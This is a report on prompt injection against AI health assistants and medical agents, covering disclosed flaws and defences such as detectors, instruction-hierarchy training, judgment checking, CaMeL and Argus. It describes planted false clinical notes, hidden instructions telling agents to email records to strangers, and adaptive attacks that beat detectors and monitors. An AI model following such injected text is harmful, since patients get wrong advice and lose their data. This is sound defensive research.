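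Hospitals have had privacy incidents involving AI agents, but not necessarily from injected text. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in 2024 an Otter meeting agent joined a meeting of doctors in Ontario through a recurring invitation. It recorded discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Bettelheim mentions an outsider taking over a hospital agent with injected prompts only as a possibility.

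### No disclosed attack through health connectors

Web searches for each product by name found no disclosed injection attack through ChatGPT's health feature, Claude's health connectors, Microsoft's Copilot Health or Amazon's Health AI. The searches may have missed reports from the last few weeks. An attack on Amazon's assistant would be especially serious because, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website*, it can help book appointments and manage prescriptions as well as read medical records.

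For FHIR and wearable connectors, the searches found only ordinary software flaws and automated warnings. AWS's *CVE-2026-15643* (2026) describes a flaw in an MCP server that connects assistants to FHIR records, which could have let a logged-in user obtain temporary cloud credentials. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15643* (2026) lists severity scores of 9.2 and 7.3 under two versions of one rating system. AWS fixed the flaw and warned operators not to rely on the server's read-only setting for security, because stolen credentials would keep all their permissions even with that setting on.

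AWS fixed another flaw that month in an MCP server for bioinformatics work. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-15415* (2026), someone "who can influence the MCP agent" might have been able to write files outside the intended folder. Injected text is one possible way to influence an agent, but AWS doesn't report that anyone demonstrated this.

OffSeq's *GHSA-wjhr-76vg-2hvc* describes a flaw in a Garmin software library that let other users of the same computer read login tokens. The developers have fixed it. Automated scans in Snyk's *garmin-health-analysis* (2026) and *strava* (2026) flagged two add-ons for AI agents because the add-ons read outside content, which is a possible route for an attack. The scans did not test whether such an attack works.

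The lack of disclosed attacks is weak evidence of safety, partly because the products are new. In early December 2026, the wider US launch of Health in ChatGPT was only about four and a half months old. Fixes for similar flaws in other assistants often took that long or longer:

| Flaw | Assistant | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 |
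| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | June 2025 | August 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | August 2026 |

Researchers often wait for a fix before publishing, so someone could have reported a flaw in the health feature on the day it launched without the public knowing. Companies can also find and fix flaws themselves without announcing them. Perhaps nobody has looked for flaws in less popular software. Snyk's *fhir-mcp-server vulnerabilities* lists no known flaws in one FHIR connector, but people download the connector only about ten times a week.

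Still, the absence of reports is some evidence against large data thefts through these connectors. Security companies have a strong incentive to publicize attacks on health products, and a theft affecting many users would be hard to keep quiet, so an easy, widely used way to steal records would probably have become public.

Reported vulnerabilities provide much less evidence about wrong advice than about data leaks. An assistant misled by a false note gives a plausible answer, and no data leaves the system. Even if the patient later discovers that the advice was wrong, it may look like an ordinary mistake by the model or the doctor who supposedly wrote the note.

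## Defenses that try to recognize or resist injected text

Patients are unlikely to notice plausible but wrong advice, so a defense has to deal with injected text before the answer reaches them. Developers can word the prompt to make the model more cautious with outside text, run software that finds and removes injected text, or train the model to give outside text less authority. Researchers designed most of these methods for text that contains commands, and the methods work much less well on a false clinical note that contains only an argument for a conclusion.

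### Warnings and delimiters in the prompt

The simplest defenses change only the prompt. A developer can add a warning that the record may contain text meant to change the task, or put the record between delimiters, which mark where outside text begins and ends. The developer can also use what researchers call a sandwich, repeating the task after the record so that the model reads the real request last.

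None of these methods can force a model to ignore injected text, and how much they help depends on the model. *The Model Knows Better* tests all three on MDAgents, a multi-agent medical system. A warning cut the average attack success rate from 26.8% to 18.7% when MDAgents used Qwen3.8-27B, but made no difference when it used Llama-3.3-70B. MDAgents did slightly worse with delimiters on both models, perhaps because a false clinical note already looks like data, which the user wants the model to rely on.

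*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for agents that use tools. On the AgentDojo benchmark, repeating the user's request lowered the average attack success rate against GPT-4o from 26% to 19% and raised the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed from 78% to 85%. Repeating the request is therefore worth doing, but too many attacks still succeed for developers to rely on it.

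### Detectors that flag or remove text

A detector examines the outside text separately, either before the main model reads it or alongside. The detectors in the medical comparison work in different ways:

- PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier, trained on examples, that scores how likely a text is to contain an injection.
- DataSentinel gives a model a simple task with a known answer, together with the suspect text. If the model gets the task wrong, the text has probably redirected it.
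- PromptArmor asks a general language model to find any injected text, which the software then removes.

Defenses also differ in what they do after detecting an injection. In the medical tests, the assistant gave no answer when PromptGuard 2 or DataSentinel flagged a record. This prevents bad advice, but one planted passage could then stop the assistant from answering. PromptArmor instead removes the suspect passage and lets the assistant continue.

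Detectors can also raise false alarms. One classifier that Zhang and colleagues tested intervened in 61% to 65% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model. PromptGuard 2 did much better on medical exam questions, where it didn't change accuracy when there was no attack. But exam questions contain far fewer instructions than real records do. A discharge letter may tell the patient to stop a drug before surgery or repeat a blood test in six weeks, and a detector has to let these instructions through.

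### Training a model to favor trusted instructions

Developers can also train the model to resist injected text. OpenAI's version, the instruction hierarchy, ranks the sources of text in a model's input. The model provider's system message comes first, then the application developer's message, then the user's, and finally whatever a tool returns. A health record fetched through a connector is tool output, so it ranks lowest.

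In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) define the rule with sets. B starts as the set of all possible replies. For each source, in order of rank, C is the set of replies that satisfy its instructions. If B and C overlap, the overlap becomes the new B. If they don't, B stays the same and that source's instructions have no effect.

Suppose the developer forbids the assistant from sending data elsewhere, the user asks for a summary of her cholesterol results, and a lab comment contains an instruction to email them to a stranger. The assistant can't follow both the developer's rule and the instruction in the comment, so it should ignore the comment.

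The rule is less useful when instructions don't conflict. Many good summaries could also mention a particular supplement, so an instruction in a lab comment to mention it could pass the test as written. In practice, however, OpenAI treats tool results as untrusted and trains its models to ignore instructions in them. A false consensus note is even harder to defend against because it contains no instruction to rank.

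Other training methods separate instructions from data more directly. StruQ puts them in different parts of the input and trains the model to follow only the instruction part. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of replies to a prompt that contains an injected instruction, so it learns to prefer the reply that ignores the injected instruction. Meta-SecAlign is a Llama model trained this way.

If every training example with a password calls for a refusal, the model may learn to refuse whenever it sees a password. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. They also had another model write new attacks throughout training, targeting the current version of the model being trained, so that it couldn't succeed by memorizing a fixed list of attacks.

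The trained version of GPT-5-Mini followed the instruction hierarchy in an average of 94.1% of cases across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1%. Its robustness against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, a large improvement, though the testers still got through about 12% of the time. The training made the model slightly less useful in ordinary conversation, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

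### How the defenses compare on medical questions

*The Model Knows Better* has the most complete comparison of these defenses in medicine. The researchers repeated their exam-question experiment with each defense in place, including one of their own, which checks the clinical judgments in the record. This table shows the results for MDAgents:

| Defense | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: correct without attack | Llama: attack success | Llama: correct without attack |
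|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 89.3% | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 90.5% | 61.1% | 78.8% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 18.7% | 89.3% | 36.3% | 81.4% |
| PromptArmor | 15.0% | 90.7% | 23.9% | 80.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign | – | – | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| Checking judgments | 3.7% | 89.0% | 7.4% | 81.2% |

Meta-SecAlign has no result for Qwen because it replaces the underlying model with its own version of Llama. It gave little protection here and lowered accuracy by almost 20 points.

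The averages combine two quite different problems, since two of the eight injected passages give orders and six argue. Averaging the published results separately for each group gives the following attack success rates:

| Defense | Qwen: orders | Qwen: arguments | Llama: orders | Llama: arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 25% | 98% | 48% |
| Warning in the prompt | 22% | 17% | 98% | 49% |
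| PromptGuard 2 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 48% |
| PromptArmor | 2% | 20% | 2% | 31% |
| Meta-SecAlign | – | – | 74% | 48% |
| Checking judgments | 5% | 3% | 15% | 5% |

PromptGuard 2 stopped every injected order but had no effect on injected arguments, so a developer who tested it only on orders would see no failures.

PromptArmor caught some of the arguments, including nearly all the opinions from self-described specialists. But the false expert-consensus note still succeeded in 32% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. On *MedMisBench* and *MPIB*, the benchmarks of misleading medical statements and unsafe retrieved documents, PromptArmor flagged none of the injected texts because it looks for instructions and those texts use persuasion instead.

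*MPIB* includes its own defenses, such as a more strongly worded system prompt and a step that cleans the retrieved documents. Each changed the share of harmful answers by at most five percentage points, and in some cases the share rose.

Checking judgments was the only defense that worked well against injected arguments, although it let through more injected instructions than the detectors did. The results suggest using both, with a lightweight classifier to catch instructions and a slower check for clinical claims.

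### Checking a note against the patient's findings

The checking defense removes any clinical judgment that the patient's findings don't support, whoever wrote it. It doesn't try to distinguish hostile text from honest text. The researchers got the idea from the SOAP format for clinical notes, which separates what people reported and measured from what the clinician concluded.

In their example of the newborn exposed to HIV, MDAgents recommends preventive treatment with zidovudine when the record contains no injected text. After the researchers added a note saying that expert consensus favored reassurance and follow-up, MDAgents recommended that instead. The defense then works as follows:

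1. A small model labels each sentence in the record as a finding or a judgment. Findings include symptoms, examination results and test results. Judgments include diagnoses, recommendations and instructions. Two sentences in the published extract are judgments: a true statement that a detectable viral load puts the newborn at high risk, and the injected note.
2. A larger model reads the judgments and the system's answer. If no judgment supports the answer or rules out an alternative, the answer stands. Here the injected note supports reassurance, so the check continues.
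3. The larger model compares each judgment with the findings, using its own medical knowledge. It doesn't see the system's answer. The statement about high risk passes and the injected note fails.
4. The software removes the failed note and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. MDAgents answers again and recommends zidovudine.

The separation in the first step is essential because it prevents the injected note from serving as evidence for itself. When the researchers left that step out in a smaller test, the consensus note succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%. They also tried asking the model to list the unsupported sentences in the whole record, but it flagged parts of the case description as well.

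Most failures occur in the third step, when the checker reviews the text. Among records where the system had followed the injected text, the small model correctly labeled that text as a judgment in 97%. The next step sent 96% of those on for checking, and the checker rejected the text in 87% of the records it received. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that the process catches the text in about 81% of such records.

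The defense also worked with a medical model, MedGemma-27B, cutting the attack success rate against MDAgents from 53.7% to 6.0% on 100 questions. It helped less on *MPIB*, where the share of harmful answers given by MDAgents with Qwen fell from 26.5% to 14.1%. *MPIB* items pair a clinical question with retrieved documents, so there may be few patient findings to check a claim against.

### The price of removing unsupported notes

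The financial cost is small. The researchers estimate that the checks use about 8,000 tokens per record and cost about $2 per 1,000 records at public prices. The defense calls the small model separately for every sentence, so the cost grows with the length of the record. A record 100 times as long as an exam question might cost about 20 cents to check, which is affordable, but the user might wait longer.

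The loss of true information is a bigger problem. On ordinary records with nothing added, the defense intervened about 1% of the time and changed only 0.2% of correct answers. But the researchers also added true notes, which looked like the injected ones but supported the correct answer. This table shows the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen on the main set of exam questions and of the Qwen model alone on the hardest set from *MedMisBench*:

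| Questions | No note | True note | True note with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | 89% | 98% | 93% |
| Hardest set | 37% | 83% | 52% |

The checker keeps a note only if the model can confirm it, so it tends to discard true notes on questions the model can't answer by itself. Of the removed true notes that led to wrong answers, 92% concerned questions the system also got wrong without the note.

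This weakness is a problem for a connected health assistant because patients see specialists for knowledge that other doctors, and perhaps the model, lack. A specialist's letter is most valuable when its conclusion isn't obvious from the test results, which is also when the defense is most likely to remove that conclusion. The researchers suggest giving the checker access to trusted clinical sources, which would help with general medical knowledge but less with a judgment based on something the specialist saw and didn't write down.

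An assistant could also keep the unsupported note and tell the patient that the note conflicts with her test results, or that the assistant couldn't confirm its conclusion, so that she could ask her doctor. This would help only if the note no longer influenced the rest of the answer.

### A falsified finding passes as evidence

The defense assumes every finding in the record is true. If someone changes a lab value, the first step labels it as a finding, and the checker then uses it to judge everything else. The researchers acknowledge this limit and say that such a change has to be checked at the source of the data.

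In the newborn's case, the checker would miss a viral load wrongly recorded as undetectable, and that error could lead it to reject the true statement about high risk and accept the false reassurance. A better medical model wouldn't necessarily help, because reassurance might be reasonable given the false result.

An assistant could check a value at its source by comparing it with the laboratory's own record, or by verifying a digital signature if the record has one. It could also look for values that don't fit earlier results, though a sudden change may be what the patient needs to know about.

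### When the attacker adapts

The results so far, including the 4% to 7% success rate against the checking defense, come from passages that the researchers wrote in advance. Against the same defense, a model that rewrote the passage after each failure succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defense.

That attacker didn't know about the defense. The researchers also wrote fixed passages aimed at each step of the process, and these succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases. They didn't report a test in which the attacker had both advantages.

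Nasr and colleagues, whose results for prompt-based defenses appear earlier, tested 12 published defenses in all, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them:

| Defense | Type | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
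| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | Over 90% |
| Model Armor (Google) | Detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Detector with a hidden test | Every case tested |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used each defense's original test. In AgentDojo, only 2% of the fixed attacks had succeeded against Meta-SecAlign. In a competition, more than 500 people collectively broke every scenario in a selected group, while an automated search broke 69% of them.

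In the detector tests, the search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who plants a note in a stranger's record is unlikely to see that score. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

They also draw a lesson from research on image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks repeatedly failed. Only training that kept generating new attacks gave meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack it included. OpenAI's later training method follows this approach, which may explain why it held up better against human testers than StruQ and Meta-SecAlign did against adaptive attacks, though the tests were different.

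### Replies in 2026

Later studies mostly confirm the problem but disagree about its size. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each defense with the most successful adaptive one. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate across defenses was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues found a much larger increase, so results evidently depend on the attack method and the model as well as the defense.

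The same study criticizes defenses that examine each piece of outside text without checking whether the agent is still doing what the user asked. It proposes training the model to reason about whether it is. This should help when injected text leads to an unrelated action, but it offers less protection against false medical advice, because an assistant that explains a lab result wrongly is still doing the task.

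*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations with an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary software, which checked each reply before delivery, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This kind of filter can work when the exact text to block can be specified, but wrong medical advice has no fixed wording to search for.

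*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that improving a single detector brings diminishing returns, and that developers should combine signals an attacker can't easily control, such as the origin of a text and disagreement between models. The experiments on medical teams show that disagreement fails as a signal when all the models read the same false note, because they tend to make the same mistake. The checking defense avoids part of this problem because the checker compares the note with findings that don't include it.

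The newest models have become very good at resisting familiar attacks. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether such results mean the problem is nearly solved. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, they had a group of AI agents search together for text that would make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. In one of the 100 scenarios, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the model to record particular vital signs in a health tracker.

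This table shows the share of scenarios in which the model resisted every attempt. The agents could make up to 320 attempts in each scenario, and the middle columns count only the first 150:

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
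| Kimi K3 (open) | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 7% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon looked completely secure until the researchers used a stronger attacker. A developer can't assume that today's result will hold, because attackers will get better models too. Given the open models' results, health companies that want to run such a model on their own servers for privacy would need much stronger protection around it.

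The experiment also makes attacks look easier than they would be against a finished product. The researchers turned off Gemini's usual external defenses, and the unwanted actions were harmless, so the model was less likely to refuse them. In a smaller test with those defenses on and AgentDojo's more obviously malicious goals, a version of the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

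The companies don't describe the problem as solved. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

### AgentSentry: testing why an agent wants to act

Zhang and colleagues' defense, AgentSentry, examines the agent's next action. Each time a tool returns data, AgentSentry pauses the agent and reruns the next step without carrying anything out. It compares what the agent proposes after reading the original data with what the agent proposes after reading a version with the embedded instructions removed. If the agent proposes an action only after reading the original data, that action probably came from the injected text rather than the user's request.

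In one example, the user asks the agent to arrange a lunch, and a calendar event's description contains an instruction to forward her email to an outsider. The agent looks up a contact and creates the lunch event, and AgentSentry allows both steps because the agent would still propose them if the description were cleaned. When the agent then tries to open unread email, AgentSentry detects that this step depends on the injected text and blocks it. It then removes the text and lets the agent finish.

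With AgentSentry in place, none of the 949 attacks on each of three models succeeded, so the true success rate for attacks of this kind is probably below about 0.4%. AgentSentry intervened unnecessarily in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks, far less often than most of the other defenses tested.

In the office workspace tasks, the full system, which lets the agent continue after an alarm, completed 92% of the users' tasks while avoiding the attacker's goal. A version that stopped at each alarm was equally secure but completed only 55%. On harmless tasks, however, the average duration rose from 17 to 38 seconds and token use increased 2.5 times.

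The protection weakened in longer tasks, which matters for an assistant that works through years of records. Eleven of 96 attacks succeeded when the injected text had to survive in memory, take effect later or combine with text from other sources. Zhang and colleagues also adapted 36 attacks to AgentSentry's design. Nineteen worked without a defense, and two of those still worked against AgentSentry.

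Both surviving attacks supplied a plausible but false recipient and gave no instruction. AgentSentry can detect whether an action depends on embedded instructions, but not whether a value in the data is true. The checking defense likewise can't detect a falsified lab result. These tests also counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out an unauthorized action, so an assistant that gave wrong advice after reading a false note would have passed.

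### Reading a medical model's internal state

Some researchers look for signs of an injection in a language model's activations, the internal numerical values it produces as it processes text. Simple classifiers can sometimes recognize an injection from these values, but they give only a score.

Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, used a method that turns a model's activations into readable text. One model, the verbalizer, describes the activations, and another reconstructs them from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the activations. A separate model then judges whether the description shows signs of manipulation. This model never sees the patient's record, so injected text in the record can't influence it directly.

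The researchers tested Gemma-3-27B on 50 real, de-identified discharge summaries and 19 medical images. One attack made the model leave diagnoses out of a summary, and another made it recommend particular drugs while appearing neutral. They presented the injected instructions either as an institutional style guide or as a forged system message. The table shows how many of the 50 attacked text cases the judge flagged:

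| Attack | Presented as | Flagged from internal state | Flagged from answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit diagnoses | Style guide | 49 | 2 |
| Omit diagnoses | System message | 45 | 1 |
| Recommend drugs | Style guide | 39 | 12 |
| Recommend drugs | System message | 7 | 0 |

On clean text cases, the judge raised at most two false alarms in 50. Two physicians who read a sample of the answers flagged almost none of the summaries that left out diagnoses. A doctor who reviews only the assistant's answer can't easily notice what is missing, so human approval would not be a reliable safeguard here.

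The most worrying attack is in the last row of the table, where the judge is weakest. It led Gemma to recommend the chosen blood-pressure drug in all 50 cases, but the judge found signs of it in only seven. On Llama-3.3-70B, the judge flagged the attack no more often than it flagged clean records.

All the attacks in this experiment contained instructions. A false consensus note might leave a weaker trace, because a model that relies on the note is doing ordinary clinical reasoning from bad information. The description might mention the false conclusion, but a judge that can't see the record would have trouble identifying the conclusion as false.

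The monitor also needs the model's activations, which companies using a closed model through an online service normally can't access. It takes a lot of compute too, since the verbalizer has to describe every token of the answer. Hauke and colleagues suggest combining the monitor with a simpler numerical classifier to catch what it misses. They haven't tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it, and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks have already fooled other activation-based detectors.

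## Defenses that limit what the assistant can read and do

Attackers who adapt their text have got past most of the detectors and training methods that researchers have tested. A developer can assume that some injections will succeed and design the surrounding software so that they can do little harm. The software might withhold data that isn't needed to answer a question, or deny the model that reads outside text access to tools that send or change information.

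These measures can be very effective against disclosure and unwanted actions, but they help much less with wrong advice.

### Design patterns for assistants that read outside text

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to build an assistant on this assumption. Their principle is that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each pattern gives up some flexibility for security. The right-hand column applies each one to health data:

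| Pattern | How it works | Example with health data |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Open the page with the latest lab results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any outside data | Read this week's workouts, then email the coach |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Find the letters that mention a penicillin allergy |
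| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another with no tools reads outside text | Take an appointment date from a letter and add it to the calendar |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and passes outside text to models without tools | Chart each month's lab results and email the chart |
| Context minimization | Software removes text from the context once the model no longer needs it | Turn a question into a record search, then drop the question's wording |

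Map-reduce is attractive for a long record because a planted letter can affect only the answer about that letter, whereas in the experiments on medical teams every agent read the same false note. But restricted answers suit only simple questions. For example, whether a drug is still safe may depend on how a later letter corrects an earlier one, so one model has to read both letters.

The paper's medical example is a chatbot that takes a patient's description of symptoms, searches a database and asks a doctor if it finds no suitable answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues trust the database and the doctor, but worry that the patient might manipulate the chatbot into misrepresenting the doctor's reply. Their design therefore removes the patient's message before the model presents that reply. In a connected health assistant, however, the user is the person to protect and the hostile text is in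 the record, so removing the user's question would not help.

The most secure version in the case converts the symptoms into a form with fixed fields and no open-ended text, which leaves nowhere to put an instruction. This part of the case does apply to outside letters, which a developer could convert into fields for a drug, a dose and a date, although those fields could still contain a false dose.

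A simpler defense is to keep the assistant from reading text it doesn't need. A booking assistant can check when the user is free without reading calendar event descriptions, where someone else may have planted text. A fitness assistant could likewise skip workout titles.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL as combining the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, with older methods for tracking where data may go.

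In CaMeL, a planning model reads the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program sets out every step before the system fetches any outside data. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and calls the tools. When a step involves reading outside text, the interpreter passes that text to a quarantined model that has no tools. The interpreter stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, and the planning model never sees it.

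This protects the sequence of steps, but injected text could still change a value, such as the recipient of an email. CaMeL therefore attaches two labels to each value, one for its sources and one for who may read it. Each time the program calls a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy written for that tool.

This structure guarantees that nothing in the record can add a step to the program and that no value can go anywhere the policies forbid. Neither protection requires a model to recognize an attack, so rewording the injected text doesn't help the attacker. But someone still has to write the right policies, as *SPA* (2026) points out about systems that rely on a separate policy for each tool.

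### Sending a coach this week's training

Suppose a runner tells an assistant built this way to "send my coach this week's training", and one of her workout titles contains an instruction to email her weight to a stranger.

1. The planning model reads her request and writes a program. It will fetch this week's workouts, find the coach's address in her contacts, have the quarantined model write a summary, and email the summary to that address.
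2. The interpreter fetches the workouts and labels them with their source and permitted readers.
3. The quarantined model reads the workouts, including the hostile title. The title may well fool it, but it has no email tool and her weight isn't in its input. It can only return text.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks that the address came from her contacts and that her coach may read her workouts. If the policy didn't cover the coach, CaMeL would ask her to confirm.

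The attack fails, and her coach still receives the summary. If the title instead falsely claims that she has recovered from an injury and is ready for hard training, the quarantined model may include that claim in the summary. Every check still passes because the program runs the same steps, and the data comes from the same source and goes to the person she named. Her coach then receives the false claim, which could lead to a harmful training plan.

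Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a similar example, in which a user asks an assistant to send his schedule to his boss. Text planted in the calendar can't add a new action, but it can change the body of the email in any way.

A stricter policy would not solve this. Data-flow systems can track how trustworthy information is as well as how sensitive it is, and *SPA* explains the usual rule that untrusted data should not influence actions that require trusted inputs. If the email tool applied that rule to the message body, it would reject the false sentence, but also the true ones, because they come from the same workouts.

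*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) finds that four independently designed systems still fail in much the same ways. In one failure, the user asks the agent to make a payment described in a document, and the document names the attacker's payment. In another, the agent quotes a hotel review word for word. The paper treats these failures as a general limit of data-flow rules. Such a rule can determine whether a review may appear in a summary, but not whether the review is true.

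That limit leaves the answers to almost all questions about health records unprotected. If the runner asks what her doctor concluded about her knee, the quarantined model reads the notes and its answer goes back to her. No rule should block that flow, whether or not someone planted a false conclusion in the notes.

### What the guarantee costs

Reports vary widely on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the reduction on AgentDojo as "comparatively modest". *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL and found that, with its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but the agent completed far fewer tasks. With the policies off, some injections succeeded.

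Two of those successes came from a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that read each step from the file, so the attacker regained control of the sequence of steps. Asking the assistant to treat data as a plan weakens the separation between the two. People could easily make a similar request about health, such as asking an assistant to do everything in a discharge letter.

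Newer systems try to reduce the cost or extend the method:

- *CaMeLoT* uses temporal logic, a formal way to state what must happen before or after what, to verify a plan before it runs.
- *SPA* applies data-flow rules to agents that keep information from one request to the next.
- *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to systems with several agents.
- *APPA* (2026) reports no successful attack in 1,320 guarded episodes while completing 64% to 91% of tasks.
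- *The LLMbda Calculus* reports near-perfect security for a system called RANDORI, with no loss of completed tasks.

The RANDORI results suggest that these defenses may not have to reduce how many tasks the assistant completes. However, none of these reports involves medical records, and better data-flow rules would still leave the false sentence in the coach's email.

### Limits enforced by the operating system

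CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent around its interpreter. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, which works beneath an existing agent on a Linux computer. Argus monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or connect to a server.

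Argus determines from the user's request which files and servers the agent may use. If the agent reads a stored password and then contacts an unfamiliar server, Argus pauses the connection before any data leaves. Simple rules settle most cases, and a language model evaluates the rest. If Argus rejects the connection, it ends only the offending process, so the agent can find another way to finish the task.

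The team tested four models on 126 attack scenarios, with five runs each, and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any run. Argus cut the attack success rate from 97% to 39% for GPT-5.1 and from 8% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7. With GPT-5.1, agents completed 98% of their tasks under Argus and 77% under CaMeL, which stopped somewhat fewer attacks. The comparison probably favors Argus, because its developers also designed the benchmark and because the attacks run through a command line, while CaMeL's policies work best with well-defined tools.

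Argus did worst when an attack looked like normal use. For three of the four models, it stopped only 20% to 47% of attacks in the groups based on ordinary file reading, web pages and searches. This matters for health data because reading a file and writing a summary is what the user wants the assistant to do. If someone runs an agent on her own computer to work with exported records, Argus could prevent the agent from uploading them to a stranger. Users can't add Argus to ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's servers.

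### A medical application with fewer privileges

Kearns's tests of the medical report application show the same division between actions and advice. The redesign replaces the single agent with several. A routing agent chooses the steps without seeing patient data, and other agents fetch the record, compare X-rays and write the report, each with its own list of permitted tools. The redesign also builds prompts on the server and includes a detector for injected text, so the results don't isolate the effect of restricting access.

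| Attacker's goal and route | Original version | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Goals outside the report task, such as disclosure | 22% | 2.5% |
| Change the Covid-19 finding through X-ray descriptions | 48% | 20% |
| Change the Covid-19 finding through visit notes | 77% | 73% |

The redesign almost eliminated attacks on data and tools. It made no measurable difference when the visit notes contained arguments or orders to change the patient's Covid-19 result. The application has to read those notes to write its report, so restricting its access doesn't remove them. Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed findings, and Kearns concludes that something other than the language model needs to verify clinical results.

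With the restrictions in place, the share of accurate reports on requests without an attack rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, so they didn't make the application less useful. A report generator performs a narrow task, so a developer can decide beforehand what each agent needs. Deciding this is harder for an assistant that answers any question a patient asks.

### How the AskWearables broker answers a question

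Minimum-necessary access means giving the assistant only the data the question requires. The term comes from a HIPAA rule that limits many disclosures of health information, but not disclosures to the patient. Kodathala and colleagues apply the principle in AskWearables, the broker that leaked data in one of 300 privacy runs.

The broker answers a question in four steps:

1. A planning model turns the question into a typed query, a form that names a measurement, an operation and a period. It sees the question and a catalog of 15 measurements but none of the stored data.
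2. A gate written in ordinary code checks the query against a grant, the permission that the user gave to one agent for one purpose.
3. Tested code computes the answer.
4. The agent receives a short packet with the result and any warnings about the data. The broker logs what it released or refused.

For example, one synthetic user asks for her total steps over seven days, but her watch recorded only four of them. The packet gives 29,680 steps and includes a warning that the true total is unknown because three days are missing.

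The broker offers eight operations, including averages, trends and comparisons with the user's normal range. It releases the answer at the lowest of four levels that it considers sufficient:

| Level | What the agent receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: flag | Whether a condition was met | She slept under six hours at least once this week |
| 1: bucket | Direction and rough size of a difference | Her sleep is moderately below usual |
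| 2: values | Numbers with units | She slept 6.2 hours a night on average |
| 3: raw | Individual samples and session details | Workouts with their titles and notes |

Each grant has a purpose, such as scheduling or sleep coaching, which determines the permitted measurements and the highest level of detail. A scheduling assistant gets level 1 at most, so it can access the fact that the user slept badly but not how long they slept. The user sets the purpose when giving consent, and the gate ignores any other purpose the agent submits because of injected text.

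Provider text such as workout titles appears only at level 3, which keeps most injected text away from the agent. The planning model never reads the record, so text in the record can't steer the query. An injection from elsewhere, such as one in an email, could still lead the agent to ask the broker for more data, but the broker couldn't return more than the grant allows.

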